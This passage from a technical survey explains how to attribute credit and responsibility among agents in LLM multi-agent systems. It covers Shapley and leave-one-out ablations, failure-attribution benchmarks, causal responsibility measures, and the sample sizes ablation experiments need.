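Judges sometimes ranked the combinations well despite getting the success rates wrong. On PlanCraft, GPT-5-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ranking when there was an orchestrator and no peer messages. Two separate sets of real runs agreed only slightly better, at 0.76 to 0.86. With both an orchestrator and peer messages, GPT-5-mini's correlation was −0.08. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, had lower correlations than GPT-5-mini in three of the four structures.

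Imagined removal is defensible as a low-effort first check for gaps obvious from the agents' roles, such as a team in which nobody can write code. It isn't reliable enough to justify dropping an agent without testing the removal in a real run.

### When leave-one-out is enough

Leave-one-out was a much better substitute for the Shapley value. Averaged over benchmarks and structures, the correlation between the two methods' rankings was 0.82 for real removal and 0.66 for model replacement. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than computing the Shapley value. The reduction was smallest for real removal, because many of the combinations that leave-one-out skips there are small teams that use few tokens.

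Some of this agreement comes from agents such as the coder and the orchestrator, which both methods easily identify as essential. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every combination and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

On WorkBench, the correlation for real removal was 0.90 under an orchestrator, but only 0.50 when the agents worked independently and 0.10 when they worked as peers. Two of the five specialists had the same role, handling customer records and email, so leave-one-out gave them little credit, as it does with any redundant components.

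Leave-one-out gave near-zero scores to most of the team, and the other three specialists had tools that no one else could use, so the shared role is only part of the explanation. Chance can decide the order when scores are this close. Two random rankings of five agents correlate at 0.50 or more 22.5% of the time, so a single correlation from a team this small is weak evidence either way.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of ranking mattered in practice. They altered agents one after another in the order each ranking gave and averaged the success rate over all steps. Leave-one-out did only 0.4 points worse than the Shapley value, compared with a typical average of 38%. This test understates the difference between the rankings because the average includes the untouched team and the team with every agent altered, where the order cannot matter. With five agents, these are two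 of the six steps. The difference is still small after allowing for this, so leave-one-out is a reasonable default unless agents duplicate one another.

### Combinations that the workflow rules out

Many of the combinations in a Shapley calculation cannot run. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DAG-Shapley, a method that saves money by skipping them and also reuses any output that would be the same in several combinations. It is for workflows in which information never travels in a loop (DAG stands for "directed acyclic graph").

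Suppose analysts A and B each send a report to a trader, who needs at least one report to act. Running all seven possible teams takes 12 model calls. Only three teams can trade (A with the trader, B with the trader, and all three together), and running those takes 7 calls. If A and B each write their report once and the trader reuses the saved reports in each team, the total falls to 5 calls. In a stock-trading test, Xia and colleagues cut the number of calls by more than 80% and reported accuracy comparable to full Shapley values.

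The skipped teams still affect the result because each counts as a zero. Suppose the system earns 9% with all three agents, 6% without B and 3% without A. The Shapley values are then 3 points for A, 1.5 for B and 4.5 for the trader. Because no team can earn anything without the trader, it gets half the credit even if it only follows the reports. If a simple rule that buys whatever the analysts recommend would earn 8%, replacing the trader with that rule would lower the return by only 1 point.

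Lu and colleagues similarly object that scoring every failed team zero mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. The zeros are easier to defend in trading than elsewhere, since a system that cannot trade neither gains nor loses money. It is much less clear what score to give a committee that fails to set an interest rate. DAG-Shapley is a good choice when the workflow is fixed, has no loops and has a natural score for failure. It does not suit debates, where an agent's later messages depend on who replied to the earlier ones.

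### Choosing whose prompt to improve

HiveMind uses its Shapley values to choose which agents' prompts to rewrite. Lu and colleagues doubt that scores based on removal are right for this, because an essential agent, such as the coder, may already have a good prompt.

One study compared three ways to choose which single agent in a team gets a better prompt. Averaged over the benchmarks, the team succeeded on 44.2% of tasks when the agent was chosen by HiveMind's removal-based method, 48.0% when it was chosen by the leave-one-out effect of an optimised prompt, and 49.1% when it was chosen by the corresponding Shapley value. On WorkBench, choosing by the leave-one-out effect gained 11 points, compared with 4 for the removal-based method.

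A developer can't measure the effect of an optimised prompt before writing it, so scores based on prompt changes only help to decide which new prompts to use once they are all written. Using every new prompt is not always best. On PlanCraft, teams with three new prompts scored almost 3 points higher than teams with all of them, and used 25% fewer tokens. A developer who hasn't yet written any new prompts may still have to rely on removal scores, though these are likely to be a poor guide.

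### Better diagnoses, worse ethics

The target metric can also change which agents look useful. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a system that imitates a hospital consultation. A primary care doctor assigns the case, specialists discuss it, a lead physician summarises the discussion, and reviewers check the result for safety and record the reasoning. Every agent runs on GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues switched one role at a time to Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and ethical reasoning on 200 other questions.

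The roles ranked in almost opposite order on accuracy and ethics score. Switching the specialists to Qwen slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, the largest gain. Switching the safety reviewer lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8.

Chance could easily have produced the near-reversal in the order of the roles, because a 1-point change in accuracy is a single exam question. The ethics results are more reliable, since 6 points correspond to about 12 questions.

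The experiment compared two models in the same role with the specialists present throughout, so it also doesn't show that consulting specialists makes the system less ethical. The researchers then switched the specialists, the doctor who assigns the case and the reviewer who records the reasoning to Qwen. The ethics score rose by 4 points with no loss of accuracy. When they removed three agents outright, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points. An auditor who took the first result as a reason to remove agents could therefore have lowered the score that the audit was meant to improve.

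### Credit from a single transcript

Actually removing or replacing an agent changes what the remaining agents read and write. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu object to measuring contribution this way in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026). They argue that a contribution depends on the workflow that took place, including the order in which agents spoke and what later agents did with earlier messages, which a list of the agents present leaves out.

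This method needs only one run. A language model starts from the parts of the final output that earned points and traces each one back to the earlier statements it came from. The method then looks for the smallest groups of agents whose statements are enough to support each part, and divides the credit using the Shapley formula.

In the example, agent B finds the key evidence, C rephrases it, and E writes the answer directly from B's version. Agent A adds a background fact and D adds a summary, but E uses neither. The tracing may suggest both {B, E} and {B, C, E} as supporting groups. Since B and E are enough, the method drops the larger group and gives B and E half the credit each.

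On a medical question-answering system with three agents, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.814 with a ranking based on testing every combination. The method used 85.7% fewer model calls because it made one run instead of seven.

The researchers prove that their values equal ordinary Shapley values only under strong conditions: the transcript must contain everything relevant, the order must not matter, and no agent may mask another. Masking is common in redundant teams. For example, C might also have found the evidence but kept quiet because B had already posted it. C would then get no credit from the transcript, although it would have posted the evidence if B had been absent. The links also depend on the tracing model's judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no single correct map of a conversation.

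So a developer who wants to know what would happen without agent B still needs to run the system without it. Tracing is easier to defend as a way to identify whose statements went into an answer the system has already given.

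## Who was responsible for one particular decision

An applicant who is refused a loan will want to know what led to that refusal, but average effects can't show this. Suppose a committee decides 100 applications with and without a credit report. Adding the report changes 25 refusals to approvals and 25 approvals to refusals. Its average effect on the approval rate is therefore zero, even though it changed half the decisions.

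### The but-for test

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. When seven agents vote 7–0 to refuse, the test leads to an odd conclusion:

1. A vote caused the refusal only if the committee would not have refused had that vote been different.
2. Had any one agent voted to approve, the committee would still have refused, by 6–1.
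3. Therefore no vote caused the refusal.

The second premise is arithmetic. The conclusion is absurd, because the votes alone decided the matter, so the first premise must be wrong.

Any four of the seven votes, taken as a group, pass the test, since switching them turns 7–0 into 3–4. There are 35 such groups, and every agent belongs to 20 of them. The votes therefore caused the refusal together, but the test doesn't show how much any one of them mattered.

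Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how responsible each voter is for an outcome. On their account, a vote is a cause of the outcome if it would have been decisive after some change to the other votes. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change first. In a 7–0 vote, three other agents would have to switch to make it 4–3, where each majority vote is decisive, so k is 3 and each agent's responsibility is 1/4.

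| Vote to refuse | Passes the but-for test alone? | k | Responsibility of each agent in the majority | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | No | 3 | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| 6–1 | No | 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 5–2 | No | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 4–3 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Agents in the minority have no responsibility for the refusal. The degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1 (in a 4–3 vote, four agents each have a degree of 1), so they can't be used to divide a fine. Shapley values can be used for this because they add up to 1 if switching a vote counts as removing it. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), degrees of responsibility match, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

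The result also depends on how finely the analyst describes the events. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the description records only who threw, both throws are causes. If it also records whose rock hit, only Suzy's throw is a cause, with a responsibility of 1/2. A similar case arises when two agents find the same evidence and the second does not post it because the first already has. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that there may be no single right description. He sees it as an advantage that, with this definition, people can argue about which description is better.

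Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an agent that relied on a false figure from a normally reliable tool could be fully responsible for a refusal but hardly to blame. Both measures leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had, so they don't determine moral responsibility.

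### Power before the vote

Voting power is the probability, before anyone has voted, that an agent's vote will be decisive. In a committee of seven, an agent is decisive when the other six split three to three. Those six can vote in 64 ways, 20 of which are even splits, so each agent's voting power is 20/64, or about 31%. This is also the Banzhaf value of a vote.

The calculation treats all 64 patterns as equally likely, which suits a designer choosing a voting rule without knowing anything about the cases. If each agent independently votes to refuse with probability 0.9, the chance of an even split falls to 1.5%.

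All seven agents have the same power, regardless of how the vote turns out. After a 4–3 vote, the four in the majority each have a responsibility of 1 and the other three have none. Someone asking about a particular refusal needs the responsibility values.

### When the agents have persuaded each other

These calculations assume that each vote can change while the others stay fixed. This may be unrealistic after a debate, because changing what one agent said early on could change how the others voted.

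In the earlier debate, agent A's message about energy subsidies persuaded B and C to switch from Hold to Raise. Based on the final 3–0 vote alone, each agent's responsibility is 1/2. But if A had argued for Hold instead, B and C would have stayed with Hold, so A's message has a responsibility of 1.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) shows how to measure how much of an action's effect passes through particular agents. In the committee example, the analyst keeps A's message but makes B vote as it would have if A had argued for Hold. The committee still chooses Raise, by 2–1. Changing only C's vote in this way gives the same result. If both votes change, the decision becomes Hold, so the effect passes through B and C together. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends this approach by also separating the part of an effect that passes through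 the agents' surroundings.

Another problem is that the changes used to calculate k may describe situations the agents would never create. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only if the antidote is already there. The victim survives. A standard definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival because the victim would have died from the poison without it, but the assassin would not have poisoned coffee that lacked the antidote.

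Similarly, the figure of 1/4 for a 7–0 vote is based on a hypothetical committee in which three of the agents vote to approve. Three agents might never vote that way if all seven had just read the same convincing argument for refusal.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They tested older definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, in which the players took 12 actions in total. In most games, at least two actions violated a condition that the new definition meets. When they corrected for this and a related problem, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method used to assign responsibility.

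### Rerunning a recorded episode

An experimenter can test what effect an early message had by rerunning the episode from that point. This requires a saved copy of the system's state at every step, including the messages so far and, for an agent that browses the web, its browsing history. The experimenter loads the state, edits one message and lets the agents continue. Both runs are identical up to the edit, so nothing earlier can explain a difference in outcome.

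A change in the decision after an edit can still be due to chance. If the committee would approve the loan in 40% of continuations without any edit, an edit that does nothing will also be followed by approval 40% of the time. The experimenter therefore needs many reruns with the edit and many without it, all from the same step. If the committee approves the loan in 90% of reruns with the edit and 40% without it, the edit raised the probability of approval by 50 percentage points.

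Even this doesn't establish what would have happened in the recorded run. Suppose an agent refuses half the time whether or not it reads a certain message, and in the recorded run it read the message and refused. If each random draw leads to the same answer with or without the message, the agent would have refused anyway. If the draw that led to Refuse with the message leads to Approve without it, the message was decisive. No number of reruns with fresh random draws can distinguish these two cases.

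Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that choosing between such accounts requires a further assumption, and they assume a particular rule for how the original random draws would turn into new actions. A language model's random numbers can also be saved and reused, but if the edited text differs in length, the same number may be used to choose a completely different word.

### Finding the mistake by reading the log

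Reruns are expensive, so many researchers instead ask a language model to read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failure logs from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each a team for a single task, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose logs have up to 130 steps.

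Three experts spent 84 hours examining logs to find the "decisive error" in each, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If a log had several, they chose the earliest. They did not rerun the systems to test their judgments.

The definition is a but-for test, so it identifies neither mistake as decisive when a run contains two independent mistakes that are each enough to ruin it. Correcting one leaves the other. The definition also allows the actions after the corrected step to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This makes the test lenient, because those adjustments, rather than the correction, may rescue the run.

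Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Later researchers tried more elaborate methods:

- Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, first flag suspicious steps, such as repeated commands or an agent exceeding its authority, and then ask the model to find the mistake with these in mind.
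- Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have one agent turn the log into a graph of which work influenced which. Another agent follows the graph back from the failure and checks it against the log.
- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small network to recognise mistakes from the internal activity of a language model as it reads the log.

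The table shows how often each method named exactly the right step (%).

| Method | Model reading the log | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | GPT-4o | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| All at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 22.4 |
| Suspicious steps first | GPT-4o | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 29.3 |
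| Trained network | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4 | 33.3 |

Much of the progress since 2025 comes from better models. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.4% on the short logs with the simplest method, and the influence graph added 9 points. The format of the log also matters a lot. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised the older Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4%.

As a control, Sun and colleagues flagged steps at random. On the short logs this scored 31.8%, almost as much as flagging suspicious steps, so the choice of steps hardly mattered there. On the Magentic-One logs, random flagging scored 14.8%, about half as much as flagging suspicious steps. The benchmark has only 58 of these longer logs, so the 4-point gap between the two best methods amounts to about two logs.

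Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 6.9%. The logs involve about six agents on average, and a judge can name the right one for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues found their three methods more useful for overall statistics than for single cases. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error.

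### Are the labels right?

Some of the answers scored as wrong may be defensible. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One logs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents shared the fault, as when one gave an impossible instruction and the other then clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the certain labels and 7% of the uncertain ones.

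*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with this problem by letting experts give several valid attributions for each failure. Its benchmark has 289 logs.

Other researchers avoid uncertain labels by inserting the mistakes themselves. Jin and colleagues' method scored 91.4% on one such benchmark, Who&When Pro. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted mistakes can be easy to recognise without understanding what went wrong. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of them by processing the agent's reasoning one step at a time.

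In one of these systems, the agent also stopped writing out its reasoning after the inserted mistake, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these logs scored just as well, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, while judges without this training lost at most 9. The 91.4% may therefore partly reflect such clues, and Who&When's natural failures are a better guide to how these methods would perform on a real committee.

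### Testing a diagnosis

Ma and colleagues test a diagnosis by rerunning the system. Their program, DoVer, splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task and has a language model suggest a mistake in each. It then edits the coordinating agent's plan or instructions at the suspected step and reruns the system from there three times.

DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If they don't, but the agents followed the edit in at least two, the diagnosis is partially validated when those reruns got measurably closer to the goal and refuted when they did not. All other results are inconclusive. Across three sets of Magentic-One tasks, the 234 diagnoses came out as follows:

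| Result | Diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partially validated | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

In one refuted case, DoVer attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file again changed nothing. Inconclusive results often had a practical cause. For example, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

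The reruns succeeded 18% of the time on the Who&When tasks and 28% on an easier set. Two methods that gave the system feedback only at the end of a run fixed none of 26 failures. This suggests that intervening where a run seems to go wrong helps.

DoVer's main comparisons don't include reruns from the same step without an edit, so they don't show how many of the successes were luck. If a run has a 30% chance of succeeding from a given step without an edit, at least two of three reruns will succeed 22% of the time, and DoVer will then "validate" a useless edit. This matters most for DoVer's best result, a 49% success rate on maths problems with a different team of agents. That team had solved 91% of the 2,400 problems at the first attempt, so it might have solved many of the rest by trying again.

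A successful edit also doesn't prove that the original step was a mistake. Better instructions may make a run succeed by supplying a hint that no reasonable agent would have needed. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, which is a good reason not to call any one of them the cause. A useful control would be to give an equally helpful hint at a step that nobody suspects.

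### Breaking the intermediate steps

Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, studied teams of agents that write programs, such as MetaGPT. They traced 83 of 100 failed runs to flaws in the agents' intermediate outputs, and correcting these flaws by hand fixed 78. When GPT-4o read the outputs and named the cause, it agreed with human annotators only 41% of the time.

The researchers then divided the intermediate outputs into features, such as the choice of programming language. They used a language model to introduce realistic errors into these features, alone and in combination, and checked whether the final program still worked. In 78.8% of cases, the programming language affected the result only when another feature changed too. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this. Improving the three features ranked most important repaired 73.6% of failures.

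Lyu and colleagues base their ranking on a responsibility formula, 1/(1 + |W|), that looks like Chockler and Halpern's 1/(1 + k). But W contains the features that have to stay as they were, while k counts the votes that have to change. Taken literally, Lyu and colleagues' formula would give any four votes in a 7–0 decision a responsibility of 1 as a group, and no single vote would be a cause.

The ranking shows which features a correct program usually depends on. Such a feature can still have worked correctly in the run that failed, so the ranking is a good guide to where a developer should look first, but not a substitute for checking the individual run.

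In *CAIR*, Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) rank agents by influence, whether the outcome is good or bad. They replace an agent's output with one that is as different as possible but still a valid response, then measure how much the final answer changes. They reduce this figure by the size of the change to the agent's output multiplied by the share of agent calls made from that point on, including the agent's own. They also add points if the replacement changes which agents run or in what order.

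The subtraction disadvantages early agents. If the first of four agents writes an answer that the others pass on unchanged, its output and the final answer change by the same amount, so its score for changing the answer is zero. The last agent would score three quarters of the change if its output and the final answer also changed by the same amount.

Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR on 30 small systems. Its top-ranked agent matched the top agent in a reference ranking 76% of the time, compared with 16% for random choice. The reference ranking was itself an estimate from a statistical model trained on recorded runs. When agents worked in a fixed chain, CAIR's top agent matched the reference only 35% of the time, compared with 48% for a simple measure based on how the agents were connected.

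For a new request, CAIR finds the most similar request that it tested in advance and returns that request's ranking of the agents, without testing them again. This is fast enough to choose which agents' outputs to screen for harmful content, and it reduced delays by 27%. But two loan applications that match the same stored request will get the same ranking, even if different agents were responsible for the two decisions.

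## How many cases and runs an ablation needs

Rerunning a single case can show what affected that decision, but a component's measured average effect also depends on which cases the experimenter tests. Suppose a committee gets 52% of 60 cases right with the text and 47% without it, a difference of three cases. The text may be useful, but a repeat of the experiment might show no drop.

### Four sources of variation

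A repeat could give a different result for four reasons, each with its own remedy:

| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The choice of cases | More cases |
| Random sampling within a run | More runs per case, or more cases |
| The wording of the agents' instructions | More wordings |
| The provider's service | More runs if it fluctuates at random; running all conditions side by side if the model changes |

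Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for how such sources add up. In simplified form, with n cases, v wordings and r runs of each case with each wording, it is

variance of the average score = C/n + W/v + I/(nv) + R/(nvr)

C measures how much scores differ between cases, W between wordings, and R between runs. I measures how much the effect of a wording depends on the case. If the experimenter uses only one wording, adding cases or runs does not reduce W. In Messing's safety and ideology tests, standard errors that ignored choices such as the wording or the model that judged the answers were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

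Paraphrases of the same case should count as one case. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked most questions in six wordings and treated the six answers as one unit, because they tend to be right or wrong together.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness within runs. At temperature zero, an agent that was right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another may always be right on the first and always wrong on the second. Repeated runs then agree, but the variation between cases grows, and more runs cannot reduce it. In an example Miller gives, that variation triples.

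A hosted model can also change during an experiment. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If an experimenter runs the full system in March and the ablated one in May, adding runs will not separate the component's effect from such a change.

### How much agents vary between runs

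In the largest measurement of this kind, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks, 60,000 attempts in all. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, and it would be about 4 points on 60 tasks of the same kind.

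Setting the temperature to zero did not make runs identical. In one pair of runs at that setting, an agent produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and failed, while in the second it searched the whole folder and succeeded.

Other measurements show how unreliable a single result can be. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted each of 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each test 30 times and found that the best reasoning strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

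Variation is smaller in some systems. *MemCode* (2026) reports that six runs of a memory system on GPT-4o-mini, the model in the Federal Reserve study, differed by at most 0.84 points over 1,540 questions. Yet *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the same model's output differed about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. Both results can hold because many differences in wording don't change the answer, and the effects of others cancel out over that many questions.

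Committees can amplify small differences. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five agents debate policy options for 20 rounds. Harmless changes to wording or formatting often changed the final decision, even on a machine configured so that reruns were identical. Identical committees also diverged when run through a commercial service at temperature zero. The fitted distance between runs on one health policy question grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when the agents shared a model and had no roles, and fivefold when they ran on different models.

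Removing a component can therefore change how much a committee's results vary as well as how good they are. When Shimao and colleagues let agents see 3 earlier arguments instead of 15, runs diverged more slowly in all four scenarios tested. An experimenter should estimate the variation separately for each condition by repeating the whole debate, because the votes within one debate are not independent.

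### What 60 cases can show

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited data would give. For an accuracy p measured on n cases with one run each, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 60, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a measured accuracy of 52% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 64%.

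If the full and ablated systems answer different sets of 60 cases, the standard error of the difference between them is 9.1 points. Testing both on the same cases is better, because hard cases lower both scores and largely cancel out. In such a paired comparison, only the cases that one system gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If d is their share, the standard error of the difference is approximately

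√(d/n)

If exactly one of the two systems is right on a fifth of the 60 cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 5.8 points. One system would have to be right on at least 10 of those 12 cases for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A split of 8 to 4, a difference of almost 7 points in accuracy, could easily occur by chance.

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. To detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level, the experimenter needs about

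n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/δ²

cases. For a difference of 5 points and d = 0.2, that is about 630. With 60 cases the power is only about 14%, and a true effect would have to be about 16 points to reach 80%.

### More cases or more runs?

Some of the disagreement between two systems comes from chance within runs. Kaplan's null test measures this by comparing a system with itself. Suppose two runs of the full system differ in correctness on 15% of cases, and the full and ablated systems differ on 20%. If both systems are equally noisy, chance within runs accounts for 0.15 of d and real differences between cases for the other 0.05. Running every case r times and averaging the scores then replaces d with 0.05 + 0.15/r. To detect 5 points, the experimenter would need:

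| Runs per case | Cases | Total runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 630 |
| 2 | 390 | 780 |
| 5 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 180 | 3,600 |

If new cases are easy to get, running each one once makes the best use of a fixed budget. In Messing's test on a general knowledge exam, asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget mainly on more questions and then on other wordings.

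Repeated runs are worthwhile when cases are scarce, as with central bank meetings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers a benchmark of 164 programming problems, where an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8, and adding many runs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. But in the earlier example, 60 cases could not reliably reveal an effect below 8 points even with unlimited runs.

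Comparing a few run averages does not account for this limit. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, but only on the same 500 tasks. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, which is harder to estimate but is usually what a developer wants to know.

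*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows that run averages can mislead. With three runs per condition, one difference came out at more than 30 standard deviations because averages over the same questions hardly varied between runs. The researchers warn against reading this as an ordinary effect size and note that comparing the conditions on each of the 5,000 questions would be a stronger test and need no further model calls.

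### Interactions cost four times as much

In a two-by-two design with components A and B, the main effect of A is

½ [f(AB) + f(A) − f(B) − f(none)]

The interaction combines the same four scores with different signs, and each counts fully instead of half. If the four scores are equally variable and equally correlated, the interaction therefore has twice the standard error. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many cases. If every case goes through all four conditions and any two conditions differ on a fifth of cases, the numbers are:

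| Effect | Standard error with 60 cases | Cases needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 4.1 points | 314 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 5.8 points | 628 |
| Interaction | 8.2 points | 1,256 |

Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) arrives at 16 by assuming the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which multiplies the required sample size by four again. *Most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020) explains that some software codes the variables differently, which gives both effects the same standard error but makes the interaction's coefficient smaller. This does not make the interaction easier to detect.

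### Macro F1 needs resampling

The formulas above work for averages of separate case scores. Macro F1 is not such an average, because how much one correct answer raises it depends on the other predictions.

The experimenter can instead use the bootstrap. Each draw picks 60 cases at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and keeps each case's answers from all conditions together. The experimenter then calculates macro F1 for both conditions and takes the difference. After several thousand draws, the standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but useful for complicated scores like macro F1.

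For the full Federal Reserve committee, the published counts imply a standard error of about 0.07 for macro F1, several times the measured effect of the rate history. The standard error of the difference between two versions could be smaller or larger, depending on how often they answered the same meetings correctly.

### Picking the best of sixteen

If all 16 combinations of four components were equally good and any two gave different results on 12 of 60 cases, the top scorer would still beat the average by about 7 points through chance. An experimenter who reported that lead as an improvement would mostly be reporting luck, which is one reason Liu's striking four-component result shrank over ten seeds. The remedy is to test the chosen combination again on new cases.

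Testing many effects creates a similar problem. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Holm's method controls this risk by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For four components with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two effects count as significant.

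The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects, and would accept the first three. It suits a search for promising components, while Holm's method is better for a final decision. The statistical program described in *evalci* (2026) applies either correction to every comparison made, including those a researcher might leave out of the report.

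### When no drop means no effect

An experiment with 60 cases would miss a true 5-point drop about 86% of the time, so finding no significant drop is very weak evidence that a component is useless.

An equivalence test is better suited to showing that a component's effect is negligible. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest effect that would not matter in practice. The effect counts as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that margin. With 60 cases and a standard error of 5.8 points, the interval is 19 points wide, so even a measured difference of zero could not establish equivalence within a 5-point margin.

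Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of cases:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d/m²

With d = 0.2 and a margin m of 5 points, this gives 495 cases. If the true difference is zero, the power is only about 60%, not the 80% Singh states, because the interval can extend past the margin on either side. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the number to about 685 cases. Singh's formula is right for the one-sided question of whether removing the component lowers the score by less than 5 points, which is often all a developer needs to know.

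The margin needs a practical justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart. A researcher who calculates the margin from the results can only say which effects the data rule out, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out.

An effect can also be statistically significant but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on puzzles in English and Korean, using a margin of 10 points for negligible differences. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points.

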